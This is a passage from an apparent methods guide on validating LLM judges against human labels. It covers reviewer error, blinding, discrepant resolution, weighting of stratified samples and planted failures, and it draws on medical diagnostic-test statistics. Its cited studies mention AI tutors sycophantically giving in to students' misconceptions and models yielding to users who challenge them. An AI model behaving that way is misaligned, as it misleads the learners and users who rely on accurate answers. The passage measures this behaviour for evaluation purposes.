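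Having several reviewers label the same items shows where they disagree. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to users who challenge them, two people labelled the same 30 items and reached a kappa of only 0.395 on the yes-or-no question. The judge's kappa with the humans on those items was 0.405 to 0.469. If only one person had labelled each item, the researchers might have blamed the judge for this low agreement. The paper concludes that the main problem is ambiguity near the decision boundary, which is plausible, although 30 items is a small sample.

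Having two reviewers label the same items also gives a rough estimate of how often they are wrong. If they make mistakes independently and at the same rate e, they disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the items. The two *BLUEX v2* reviewers disagreed on 5.5%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.8% each. The estimate is too low if they share mistakes, because a shared mistake counts as agreement.

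Reviewers need practice before their labels count. *Thomson* (2026) recommends closing the obvious gaps in the guideline, then testing it on a calibration batch deliberately filled with edge cases. If two experts can't reconcile their verdicts, a neutral expert decides, so the label doesn't go to whoever argues longer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), the annotators discussed a set of shared training items and then discarded them, which makes sense because labels that people have discussed are no longer independent.

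The number of reviewers behind a reference label also affects how to interpret an agreement figure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the same LLM labels, on the same texts, with the labels of three individual human coders and with their majority vote. Alpha was 0.08 higher on average against the majority vote. A judge's agreement with a majority label is therefore not comparable with the agreement between two individual reviewers. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for comparing a judge with a single human reviewer, gives more stable results with more annotators per item, and needs more items when there are few annotators or only two possible labels.

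### When both verdicts are defensible

Some reviewers hesitate because they lack information, and others because the criteria allow either verdict, so the form should offer "unsure" and "either" as separate options. Items marked "unsure" should go to someone with more context or expertise, but more expertise won't settle items marked "either" unless someone changes the criteria.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied forced choice, in which each rater must pick a single label even when more than one could reasonably apply. In what the paper calls "response set" rating, each rater instead marks every label that could reasonably apply. Forced choice loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose ten raters split five to five on whether a comment is toxic. Five may be sure it is and five sure it isn't,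 or all ten may think both answers are reasonable and have picked one at random. The forced-choice data are identical, but half the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label in the first case, and all of them do in the second.

This affects the choice of judge because judges and people resolve such cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They selected the judge that agreed most with people's forced-choice labels, then measured how well it reproduced the decisions implied by people's response sets. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen with response sets. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight, but Mistral Small was the best judge under response sets. On one language-inference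 task, both approaches chose the same judge.

The existing datasets contained only forced-choice human labels, so the researchers modelled the human response sets. They varied one parameter, the chance that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and assumed it was the same for every item within a task. They could measure the corresponding figure for the judges, and on one task it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. This is direct evidence that judges differ in how they resolve ambiguous items, but the 30% depends on assumptions about the human raters.

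The easiest remedy in the paper is to add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. For existing data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset. In their experiments, 100 items with both ratings worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

Reviewers may not use a label even when it is available. The labelling scheme in *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a study of translations from Pali, included one label for items that needed more context and another for problems with the reference translation, but neither appears among the 300 human labels. Worked examples of items that deserve the "either" label would help reviewers recognise them.

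"Either" items don't fit into the two-by-two table. Medical tests that sometimes return neither a positive nor a negative result have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that discarding such results will probably bias the estimates, and suggests calculating the rates twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative.

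The same approach works for human labels. Suppose reviewers call 880 items acceptable, 80 unacceptable and 40 "either". The judge accepts 24 of the 80 and 30 of the 40, and it rejects 26 of the 880. Without the "either" items, C is 30% and W is 3.0%. Counting them as unacceptable raises C to 54/120, or 45%. Counting them as acceptable leaves C at 30% and raises W to 36/920, or 3.9%. Whoever uses the judge should decide how to count them. Rejecting every doubtful item is fine when filtering training data, but may not be when filtering a customer's work.

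### How wrong labels distort C and W

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and when unacceptable items are rare, a few mistakes can badly distort the estimate of C. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are truly unacceptable, and a good judge has a true C and W of 5% each. One reviewer labels every item and mislabels 5% of the acceptable items and 5% of the unacceptable ones, independently of the judge.

| | Truly unacceptable | Truly acceptable | Total |
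|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer rejects** | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Judge accepts, out of these | 4.75 | 42.75 | 47.5 |
| **Reviewer accepts** | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Judge rejects, out of these | 4.75 | 42.75 | 47.5 |

Measured C is 47.5/140, or 34%, almost seven times the true rate. Measured W is 47.5/860, or 5.5%, which is close to the true rate. With a 5% error rate, the reviewer labels 45 good items "unacceptable", and these are almost a third of the 140 items used to calculate C. The judge correctly accepts most of them, but each correct acceptance counts as an error. The reviewer also accepts 5 bad items, but they barely change W because it is calculated on 860 items.

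In general, with a reviewer error rate of e in both directions,

measured C = (π(1 − e)C + (1 − π)e(1 − W)) / (π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e).

With the same reviewer and judge but a π of 50%, measured C would be 9.5%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same effect in medicine. When a test and its reference both depend on experts' unreliable readings, measured sensitivity and specificity are too low, by amounts that depend on how common the condition is.

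Labelling more items doesn't help, because the estimate would only converge on 34%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large enough budget, labelling new items can be better than relabelling the same ones. That result holds under particular assumptions about comparisons with two outcomes. But second labels are worth paying for when estimating C if bad items are rare.

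All of this assumes that the judge and the reviewer make their mistakes independently. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on all 1,000 items, and both measured rates are 0% although the true rates are still 5%. If they share half of their mistakes, measured C is 25/140, or 18%, and measured W is 25/860, or 2.9%. With the same judge and the same reviewer error rate, measured C can be anywhere from 0% to 36%, depending on the overlap. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* likewise notes that an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients.

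A judge and the reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes on misleading items, such as a fluent answer with a subtle error. These shared mistakes can also distort a comparison between judges. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers could therefore score higher than a more accurate one.

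If we know how often reviewers are wrong, and their errors are independent of the judge's, we can undo the distortion. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the equations. In the example, the judge accepted 860 items and the reviewer rejected 47.5 of them. If y of the 860 are truly unacceptable, then

0.95y + 0.05(860 − y) = 47.5,

so y is 5. The same equation for all 1,000 items, of which the reviewer rejected 140, gives 100 truly unacceptable items. C is therefore 5/100, as it should be.

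The correction is very sensitive to the assumed error rate. If we had put the reviewer's error rate at 4% instead of 5%, corrected C would be 13%. At 6%, the corrected number of wrong acceptances would be negative. Choi and colleagues point out that labeling more items does not remove uncertainty about the reviewers' error rates. If those rates are unknown, a single label per item is generally not enough to determine the true figures. Reducing reviewers' mistakes is usually better than correcting for them afterwards.

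### Turning several verdicts into one label

The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts can matter as much as the number of reviewers. The next table compares six rules on the same 1,000 items and the same judge, with each reviewer wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others and of the judge. The second column counts only the verdicts needed to apply the rule. For example, if an item counts as unacceptable only when both reviewers reject it, the second reviewer can skip everything the first one accepted.

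| Rule | Human verdicts | Items labelled unacceptable | Measured C | Measured W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,000 | 140 | 33.9% | 5.5% |
| Two reviewers, unacceptable if either rejects | 1,860 | 188 | 47.1% | 5.0% |
| Two reviewers, unacceptable only if both reject | 1,140 | 93 | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Majority of three | 2,095 | 106 | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Two reviewers, an expert correctly settles disagreements | 2,095 | 102 | 7.0% | 5.0% |
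| Two reviewers, no label if they disagree | 2,000 | 93 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

Asking a second reviewer to check only the first reviewer's 140 rejections lowers measured C from 34% to 7% and adds 14% to the work. The improvement is this large because most of the harmful mistakes are good items that the first reviewer rejected.

The both-must-reject rule works less well if reviewers tend to overlook problems, as the medical annotators did. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of unacceptable items and wrongly rejects only 1% of acceptable ones. Requiring two rejections would then leave about half of the unacceptable items labelled acceptable, and measured W would rise to 9.8%. If one rejection were enough, measured W would be 5.9%, but measured C would be about 20%. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only if both annotators flagged it, and describes the result as a conservative human reference. Such a reference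 can omit real errors, so a judge that finds them can look too strict.

With three reviewers and two possible labels, there is always a majority, and the third verdict can change the label only if the first two differ. The original plan for *A Judge Should Know What Changed* was therefore to use a third annotator only for disagreements. Instead, all three annotators labelled every item, which made it possible to tell systematic disagreement from random disagreement. For example, an annotator who consistently disagrees with the other two may be reading the guideline differently. The form allowed more than two answers, and all three annotators differed on 2 of 478 items. Those items received no label, and the paper reports how many there were.

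An expert adjudicator combines the advantages of both approaches, because the reviewers handle the clear items and the expert reviews only the contested ones. For *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, an expert reviewed 65 flagged decisions, including every one on which the two annotators disagreed. The paper calls the result an "expert-adjudicated human reference", which is more informative than "ground truth". The expert can correct mistakes that both reviewers made only if some of the items they agreed on are also sent for expert review.

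Leaving disputed items unlabeled looks good in the table only because the example treats all items as equally difficult. In practice, people disagree about the hard items, and the judge is probably less accurate on those too. The FDA warns in its guidance that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is. If a check drops disputed items, its results should include how many there were and what the judge decided on them.

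### Hiding the judge's verdict

A reviewer who can see the judge's verdict is no longer an independent check on it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured this effect. In it, 410 annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, with five annotators per excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw an LLM's suggested labels.

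GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of the unaided annotators and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The same change of labels raised Llama 3.1 70B's average from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' outputs had not changed, so the whole improvement came from the reference labels. For one theme, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

Having five annotators per excerpt did not protect against the influence of GPT-4's suggestions, because all five saw the same suggestion. Annotators who worked without suggestions chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels by majority vote, compared with 81% to 87% for those who saw the suggestions. Agreement among annotators also rose when they saw the suggestions, so a high agreement score would have hidden the problem. The suggestions also did not save any time.

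These were crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be as easily swayed. But blinding takes very little effort, and without it a reader can't tell how much of the agreement is real. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), human grading of 272 items against the recorded automated verdicts confirmed 96% of them. That is how often someone who knew the verdict found it acceptable, and the same person could have reached it considerably less often alone.

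Reviewers should not see the judge's score or explanation, or be able to guess its verdict from how the items are grouped. For example, describing a batch as "rejected by the filter" reveals the verdict for every item in it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgement. This order keeps the human labels independent and still lets annotators learn from the model, which in that study found some examples they had overlooked.

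### Re-examining only the disagreements

Correcting the blind human labels only on items where the judge disagrees will bias the result in the judge's favor. Some of these disagreements will be human mistakes, and it seems wrong to count them against the judge. But a second look at only these items can turn a disagreement into an agreement and never the reverse, so the measured error can only stay the same or fall.

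Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises against calculating error rates from the revised results. In its worked example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 95.9% of 220 patients. A definitive test then settles the 9 disagreements, and apparent agreement rises to 99.5%. The example also gives the true condition of all 220 patients, so we can calculate the new test's true error rates. Missing the condition corresponds to C, and a false alarm to W.

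| Compared with | Condition missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Older test | 4/44 = 9.1% | 5/176 = 2.8% |
| Older test, with the 9 disagreements corrected | 1/46 = 2.2% | 0/174 = 0% |
| True condition of all 220 patients | 7/51 = 13.7% | 1/169 = 0.6% |

The correction moved the miss rate further from its true value, even though every change was right. Both tests had missed the same 6 patients, and because the tests agreed, nobody re-examined those patients. According to the guidance, settling the disagreements by tossing a coin would also improve apparent agreement.

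Re-examination doesn't always do this much damage. In the earlier example with one reviewer, the judge and the reviewer disagree on 95 of the 1,000 items. If an expert settles all 95 correctly, measured C falls from 34% to 4.7%, close to the true 5%. The result is accurate because the judge and the reviewer make independent mistakes, so they are rarely wrong on the same item. If they share half of their mistakes, the same procedure lowers measured C from 18% to 2.1%, less than half the true rate. The disagreements alone don't show whether the mistakes are independent or shared.

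*Refusing the Impossible* used this procedure. The researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then rechecked every disagreement against the response and the rubric. The published table uses the revised labels for the 94% agreement, the C of about 7% and the W of about 5%. Eight disagreements remained. If there had been 16 at first, for instance, and the researchers had changed half of those labels to match the judge, agreement with the blind labels would have been 88%. The blind labelling was good practice, and the recheck may well have corrected real mistakes. However, it covered only disagreements, so the 130 matches still include any responses that both the judge and the researchers got wrong. The researchers also knew during the recheck that the judge had disagreed with them.

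The solution is to re-examine some of the agreed items as well. According to the FDA, unbiased estimates require both this step and a resolver that is itself a reference standard. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits Meier (1998) with the idea of adding a random sample of agreed items, and provides a way to use it to calculate sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals without assuming independent errors. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers have proposed modifications of discrepant resolution, and that the basic version is typically not recommended.

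For an LLM judge, the expert should receive the disagreements and the sampled agreements in one shuffled batch, without either verdict. The batch should ideally include every item that both the judge and the reviewer rejected, because there are usually few of them. In the example with half the mistakes shared, there are 115 such items, of which about 22 are acceptable. Items that both accepted are harder to check because only 2 or 3 of the 835 are unacceptable, so even a sample of 167 would probably contain at most one. A report can still give the results from the blind labels first and the revised results second, so that readers can see how much the second look changed them.

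Sending an item to an adjudicator because two humans disagree does not cause this bias, since the judge's verdict does not affect which items are sent.

### Auditing an answer key

Sometimes the reference is an existing answer key. Like human labels, a key can contain mistakes, and these are often systematic because one faulty rule may have produced many of the answers. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found this in a case study on rooftop-solar regulation in India. An AI-assisted pipeline had generated applications and an answer key, which gave the decision to approve or reject each one and the clauses that justified it. Two of the researchers then labelled the cases from the source documents, and the third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the key.

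The key had the wrong outcome on 18 of the 60 cases. In 13 the decision was wrong, and in the other 5 the application failed at a different stage from the one in the key. The readers also checked 40 answers that were correct according to the key, and upheld only 23. Most of the problems they looked into arose because the program that produced each label usually checked a single rule, while the real decision also depended on another clause, often in a newer regulation. In one case, the key listed an application as approved because it met a limit on transformer capacity, but the readers rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation.

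A judge that rejected exactly the 17 answers the readers did not uphold would have made no wrong rejections, but it would have scored badly against this key, with a W of 17/40, or 42.5%.

The readers could also make mistakes. None of them was a legal professional, and the one who settled disagreements had led the pipeline that produced the key. The two annotators agreed on the decision in 80% of the 20 cases they both labelled, which would mean each was wrong about 11% of the time if their mistakes were independent. They named the same set of deciding clauses in only 15% of cases, partly because they wrote clause numbers differently and partly because more than one set of clauses could support the same outcome. Some of the 18 discrepancies may therefore be the readers' mistakes, although the common cause suggests that most are not.

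Shah and colleagues dropped the 18 cases and moved the study to an appendix. For their main results, they used the official index of internet standards, in which the publisher itself records which document replaced which. They had planned to use the solar cases only if readers upheld 95% of the answer key, and checking 40 answers was enough to show that it fell far short.

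## Choosing which items people label

People can usually label only a few hundred of the items a judge reads, and how we choose those items determines which rates we can calculate. The table compares five designs. "Direct" means that the rate among the labelled items estimates the rate in practice. "Weighted" means that we must first weight each labelled item by the number of items it represents.

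| Items that people label | C | W | π | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real traffic | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Equal numbers by human label | Direct | Direct | No | Only with π from elsewhere |
| Equal numbers by judge's verdict | Weighted | Weighted | Weighted | Weighted |
| Disputed items only | No | No | No | No |
| Planted failures | For planted faults only | No | No | No |

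### Random and balanced samples

In a random sample of real traffic (the items the judge will review in use), every item has the same chance of selection, so we can fill in the two-by-two table and calculate everything from it. The drawback is that C depends only on the unacceptable items, and the sample may contain few of them. A random sample of 400 items from the running example would contain about 40, or about 4 if π were 1% instead of 10%.

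We also have to decide what counts as one item. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) used language models to identify which of 799,675 grants to US universities were for research. Many grants have identically worded purposes, so the models had only 121,070 distinct texts to read. The text "Education" appears on 45,082 grants, so misreading it would be one error among 121,070 texts but would affect almost 6% of the grants.

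A balanced sample contains equal numbers of items that humans call acceptable and unacceptable. It gives a more precise C than a random sample of the same size, but we can't select it until people have labelled the items. To find 200 unacceptable items when π is 10%, people must label about 2,000 random items and then set aside about 1,600 acceptable ones. Those 2,000 labels form a random sample, which also provides π and a more precise W. Choi and colleagues point out this extra labelling and leave it out of their idealised comparison of label budgets. Balancing makes more sense when the labels already exist, or when a later step is expensive, such as having an expert adjudicate every item.

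If all the unacceptable items in a test set come from the judge's own rejections, where they are much more common, any judge will get a C of 0%, because it has already caught every one of them. Taking the items from user complaints or an older filter causes a milder version of the same problem, because those items may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody noticed.

A balanced sample gives direct estimates of C and W only if the items in each class are randomly selected from that class. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert-labelled set of adult content that is balanced but deliberately unlike the site's traffic. A model uses each candidate item's image to estimate how likely the item is to be in the set already, and experts label the least likely ones. This gives the set wide coverage of unusual content and makes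 it a good fixed test for comparing prompts. However, a judge's error rates on this set are not estimates of its error rates on ordinary traffic.

### Stratifying by the judge's verdict

We know the judge's verdicts before people label anything, so we can choose equal numbers of accepted and rejected items. For example, if the judge accepts 9,130 of 10,000 items and rejects the other 870, people can label 200 random items from each group.

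| Judge's verdict | Items | Labelled | Found unacceptable | Estimated unacceptable in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9,130 | 200 | 9 (4.5%) | 411 |
| Reject | 870 | 200 | 138 (69%) | 600 |

Each labelled item from the accepted group represents 9,130/200, or about 46 items, while each one from the rejected group represents about 4. With these weights, the judge accepted roughly 411 of 1,011 unacceptable items, so C is about 41%. Pooling the 400 labels without weights would put C at 6%, because the judge accepted 9 of the 147 items labelled unacceptable.

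Let N_A and N_R be the numbers of items the judge accepted and rejected, and let u_A and u_R be the shares that people find unacceptable in each group's sample. Then

C = N_A u_A / (N_A u_A + N_R u_R)

W = N_R (1 − u_R) / (N_R (1 − u_R) + N_A (1 − u_A))

π = (N_A u_A + N_R u_R) / (N_A + N_R).

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6% | 41% |
| W | 25% | 3% |
| π | 37% | 10% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 93% |

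Without the weights, this judge appears strict and seems to let through almost no unacceptable items, when the opposite is true. Two other figures need no weights because each concerns only one group. Of the accepted items, 4.5% are unacceptable, and of the rejected items, 31% are acceptable.

An equal split between the groups is also an inefficient way to estimate C. In this example, compared with a random sample of 400 items, it lowers the typical error (standard error) of W from 0.9 percentage points to 0.3 but doesn't improve that of the weighted C, which is about 8 points. Most of the uncertainty in C comes from the accepted group, where people found only 9 unacceptable items. Labelling 350 accepted and 50 rejected items instead would lower C's typical error to about 6.4 points.

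Choi and colleagues also found that equal allocation increased the error when they estimated a model's accuracy on exam questions. They grouped the model's answers by its stated confidence, and some groups were very small. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when larger groups received proportionally more.

### Verification bias

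Medical statisticians call the mistake behind the 6% figure verification bias. It occurs when a test's result affects who gets the reference check and the analysis ignores this. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

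Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 50 missed cancers and 67 detected ones, so the scan misses about 43% of cancers. This method, from Begg and Greenes, uses the same weighting as the judge example.

The problem is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. It can easily affect an LLM judge too, for example if people review decisions only when authors appeal, and authors appeal only rejections. If people label no accepted items, weighting can't correct the bias because there are no labels for those items to scale up.

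Weighting also requires choosing items at random within each group. If reviewers instead choose the accepted items that look suspicious to them, those items are more likely to be unacceptable than the rest of the group, so scaling them up would make C too high.

Even with random selection, the corrected figure can depend heavily on a few items. In the cancer example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would lower the estimated miss rate from 23% to 13%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. The study had found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

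A related problem arises when every item gets a reference label, but the judge's acceptances and rejections get different kinds. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The equivalent for a judge would be having an expert label its rejections and less experienced reviewers label its acceptances. Weights don't correct this, so the same people should label both groups.

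### Sampling suspicious items more often

To estimate C more precisely without labelling more items, we need a way to find the unacceptable items that the judge accepted. A second model or a risk score might help, but the judge's own verdict doesn't. Suppose a second model flags 600 of the 9,130 accepted items, including 300 of the 400 that are unacceptable. If we then label 80 flagged items, 250 other accepted items and 70 rejected ones, we still use 400 labels, but the typical error of C falls from 8 points to about 4.5.

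Any such design works as long as every item has some chance of selection and we record that chance. If an item's chance was p, it represents 1/p items. To estimate C, we add up 1/p for the unacceptable items that the judge accepted, and divide by the sum of 1/p for all unacceptable items in the sample.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs daily at Pinterest to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. Each item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views times a risk score from an existing safety model. The system adds a small constant to the score so that even items with very low scores can be selected. An LLM then labels the sampled items, and the estimate weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection.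 The risk score affects an item's chance of selection but is never used as its label.

In three policy areas, using the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. To measure the LLM's error rates, people label a random subsample of the same items. Dobi and colleagues warn that a convenient validation set collected another way can misstate these rates if, for example, the LLM makes more mistakes on widely viewed content.

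Sampling can favour risky items too strongly. In a simulation, using the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power, which favours high scores much more, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the unmodified score. When the sample contains very few low-risk items, each represents a huge number of others, so a single violation among them can change the estimate substantially.

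Koomullil's study shows how much a few heavy weights can matter. It grouped grant texts by how three LLMs had voted, sampled 651 of them and had three people label each one. Some of the sampled texts had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected, so they represented thousands of others. Two of the three people agreed on whether the grant was for research in 82% of the sampled texts. Weighting raised their agreement to 94%, largely because they agreed on the most heavily weighted texts.

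The groups can also be aspects of quality instead of levels of risk. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends assigning more human reviews to groups where the LLM predicts human ratings less well. The savings are largest when the LLM's reliability differs greatly between groups. However, that analysis measures reliability by correlation with human ratings, so we can't use its allocations directly to estimate C or W.

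A sample that favours difficult items describes only those items unless the results are weighted. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, checked two LLM judges that decided whether a model had complied with a request or declined it. The 100 labelled responses came mainly from groups where errors seemed most likely, such as long refusals and refusals without the usual keywords. The judges agreed with each other on 89 responses, and the human label matched their verdict on 81 of those (91%), a figure Jordan calls conservative.

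That is reasonable for raw agreement, which easier responses would probably raise, but it doesn't apply to C. If "complied" counts as accept, the judges accepted 1 of the 60 responses that the human labeled "declined" (C = 2%) and rejected 7 of the 29 that the human labeled "complied" (W = 24%). But the judges had labeled 66 of these 89 responses "declined". If they gave that label to a smaller share of all responses, the unweighted C is probably too low and W too high, as in the example with 10,000 items. To correct the rates, we would need the size of each group and the number of responses taken from it.

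The 91% agreement excludes the 11 responses on which the two judges disagreed. In the main experiment, Jordan counts such a split as non-compliance. Applying that rule to all 100 labelled responses lowers agreement to 87% and raises W to 35%.

### Labelling only disputed items

Another way to reduce labeling is to run two judges and have people label only the items on which they disagree. This finds many errors quickly, since at least one judge must be wrong on each of these items. But it gives no information about items that both judges get wrong, so we can't calculate any of the four quantities in the first table.

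*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) avoided this limitation by adding a small sample of items on which the judges agreed. It tested whether AI tutors give in when a student insists on a misconception. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 4,529 tutor responses and disagreed on 530. The researchers labelled all 530 and found that 520 were sycophantic, meaning the tutor had given in. They also labelled 100 random responses on which the judges agreed. Both judges had passed all 98 of the usable ones, but 10 were sycophantic.

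The number of responses each judge flagged implies that about 3,890 passed both judges. If 10 in 98 of those were sycophantic, as in the audit, the judges together missed about 400. The paper's overall sycophancy rate of 14.1% includes only the 10 that the audit found. Counting all 400 would raise the rate to about 23%, assuming the responses flagged by both judges really were sycophantic.

The effect on C is much larger. Claude passed only about 8 of the disputed responses, so its C on the 520 sycophantic ones is at most 2%. Adding the estimated 400 that both judges missed raises its C to about 39%. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on 10 responses, but even half as many missed cases would put C at about 25%. Without the audit, we would have known nothing about the other 3,999 responses, so the 530 labels would have been compatible with any sycophancy rate from 11% to almost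 100%.

Someone who only needs to choose between two judges can do so efficiently by labelling the items on which the judges disagree. When the judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the disputed items. The human labels supported Claude on at least 512 of the 530 disputed responses, which makes it about 11 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.2 over the full set.

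Adding more judges doesn't remove the need to check the items they agree on. In Koomullil's study, all three LLMs differed from the human reference on 3.8% of the sampled texts. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 0.2%.

Some medical studies investigate disputed results without revising the error rates, which avoids the bias of discrepant resolution. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test to check 86 disagreements between a new test and its reference. The third test matched the new test in 55, but the researchers left every result unchanged because the third test had covered only the disagreements and could itself be wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also keeps its investigation of disagreements separate from the reported performance.

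### Planted failures

A planted failure is an item with a deliberately added fault, such as a wrong figure in a correct answer or a security hole in working code. The label is known in advance, so people don't have to search through hundreds of acceptable items to find a bad one. Planting failures is often the only practical way to test for rare but serious faults. If one item in 100,000 reveals a password, even a random sample of several thousand will probably contain no examples.

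Planted faults show whether the judge catches the faults we thought of, but not how often it misses natural ones, which may be harder or easier to recognise. Suppose the judge misses 5% of obvious faults and 55% of subtle ones. If 70% of natural faults are subtle, it misses 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 55%, or 40%, of natural faults. If only 10% of the planted faults are subtle, it misses 10% of those. Planting more faults in the same proportions would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 40%.

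We could weight the planted faults to match the natural mix, but we would need a random sample of real traffic to estimate that mix. Even then, a planted subtle fault may differ from a natural one. A person who edits an otherwise good answer leaves the rest of it intact, whereas a model that misunderstands the question may make several related mistakes. If the planted faults are designed to deceive the judge, it may also miss them more often than it misses faults in ordinary use.

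The planted items alone can't provide W, because none of them is acceptable. Including the original versions lets us measure how often the judge rejects good items, although that rate applies to real traffic only if the originals are a random sample of acceptable items. We can also compare the two versions of each item. If the judge rejects both, its rejection of the faulty one is not evidence that it detected the fault. We choose π, the share of items that are faulty, and raw agreement depends on that choice.

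People should still check some of the planted items without knowing which ones contain a fault. An edit meant to make an answer wrong may leave it acceptable, and the judge would then be right to accept it.

### Choosing a small subset

When experts can label only 10 or 50 items, a random sample may be unrepresentative by chance. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by using other models as stand-ins for the human reviewers. The method first measures how closely the judge's scores agree with the other models' scores on all items. It then draws 20 random subsets and selects the one where the level of agreement is closest to that of the full set. People label only that subset, and the judge's agreement with those labels is the estimate for all items.

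The researchers tested Metric Match with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, using budgets of 5 to 50 labels. On average, its estimates were 18.7% closer to the true value than those from random samples, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. But it was closer than a random sample in only 53.8% of individual trials, and with 50 labels the two were about equally likely to be closer.

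These results are for correlations and similar measures of agreement on graded scales (such as ratings from 1 to 5), not for C or W. Unell and colleagues warn against confusing this kind of reliability with accuracy. Two of their four measures, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, reduce to φ on accept or reject verdicts, so even a perfect estimate of either wouldn't show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict.

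Matching other models also can't make unacceptable items more common. If π is 10%, a typical subset of 50 contains about 5 of them, so C can only be a multiple of 20%. If the other models overlook the same faults as the judge, a subset can match perfectly and still contain too few of those faults. Unlike a weighted sample, the method gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate in exchange for a smaller average error.

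Other selection methods also have specific purposes. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* compares seven ways of choosing items to estimate the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement between raters. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) select items for comparing text-generating models, for example those on which automatic scores vary most. These items help separate better models from worse ones, but they are probably harder than average, so a judge's error rates on them could be much higher than in ordinary use. With a small budget, we can still use other models' opinions when estimating C and W, but we should use them to set each item's chance of selection so that we can weight the results afterwards.

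## How many labelled items are needed

How precisely C can be estimated depends on how many unacceptable items people have labelled, not on the total sample size. In the running example, people labelled 1,000 items, but only 100 were unacceptable. C is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 50%. W is 3%, with a narrower interval of 2.1% to 4.3%, because it is calculated from the 900 acceptable items. Raw agreement also has a narrow interval (91.6% to 94.7%), so a paper that gives an interval only for agreement doesn't show how uncertain C is.

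### Planning the number of items

The usual planning formula is

n = 1.96²p(1 − p)/d².

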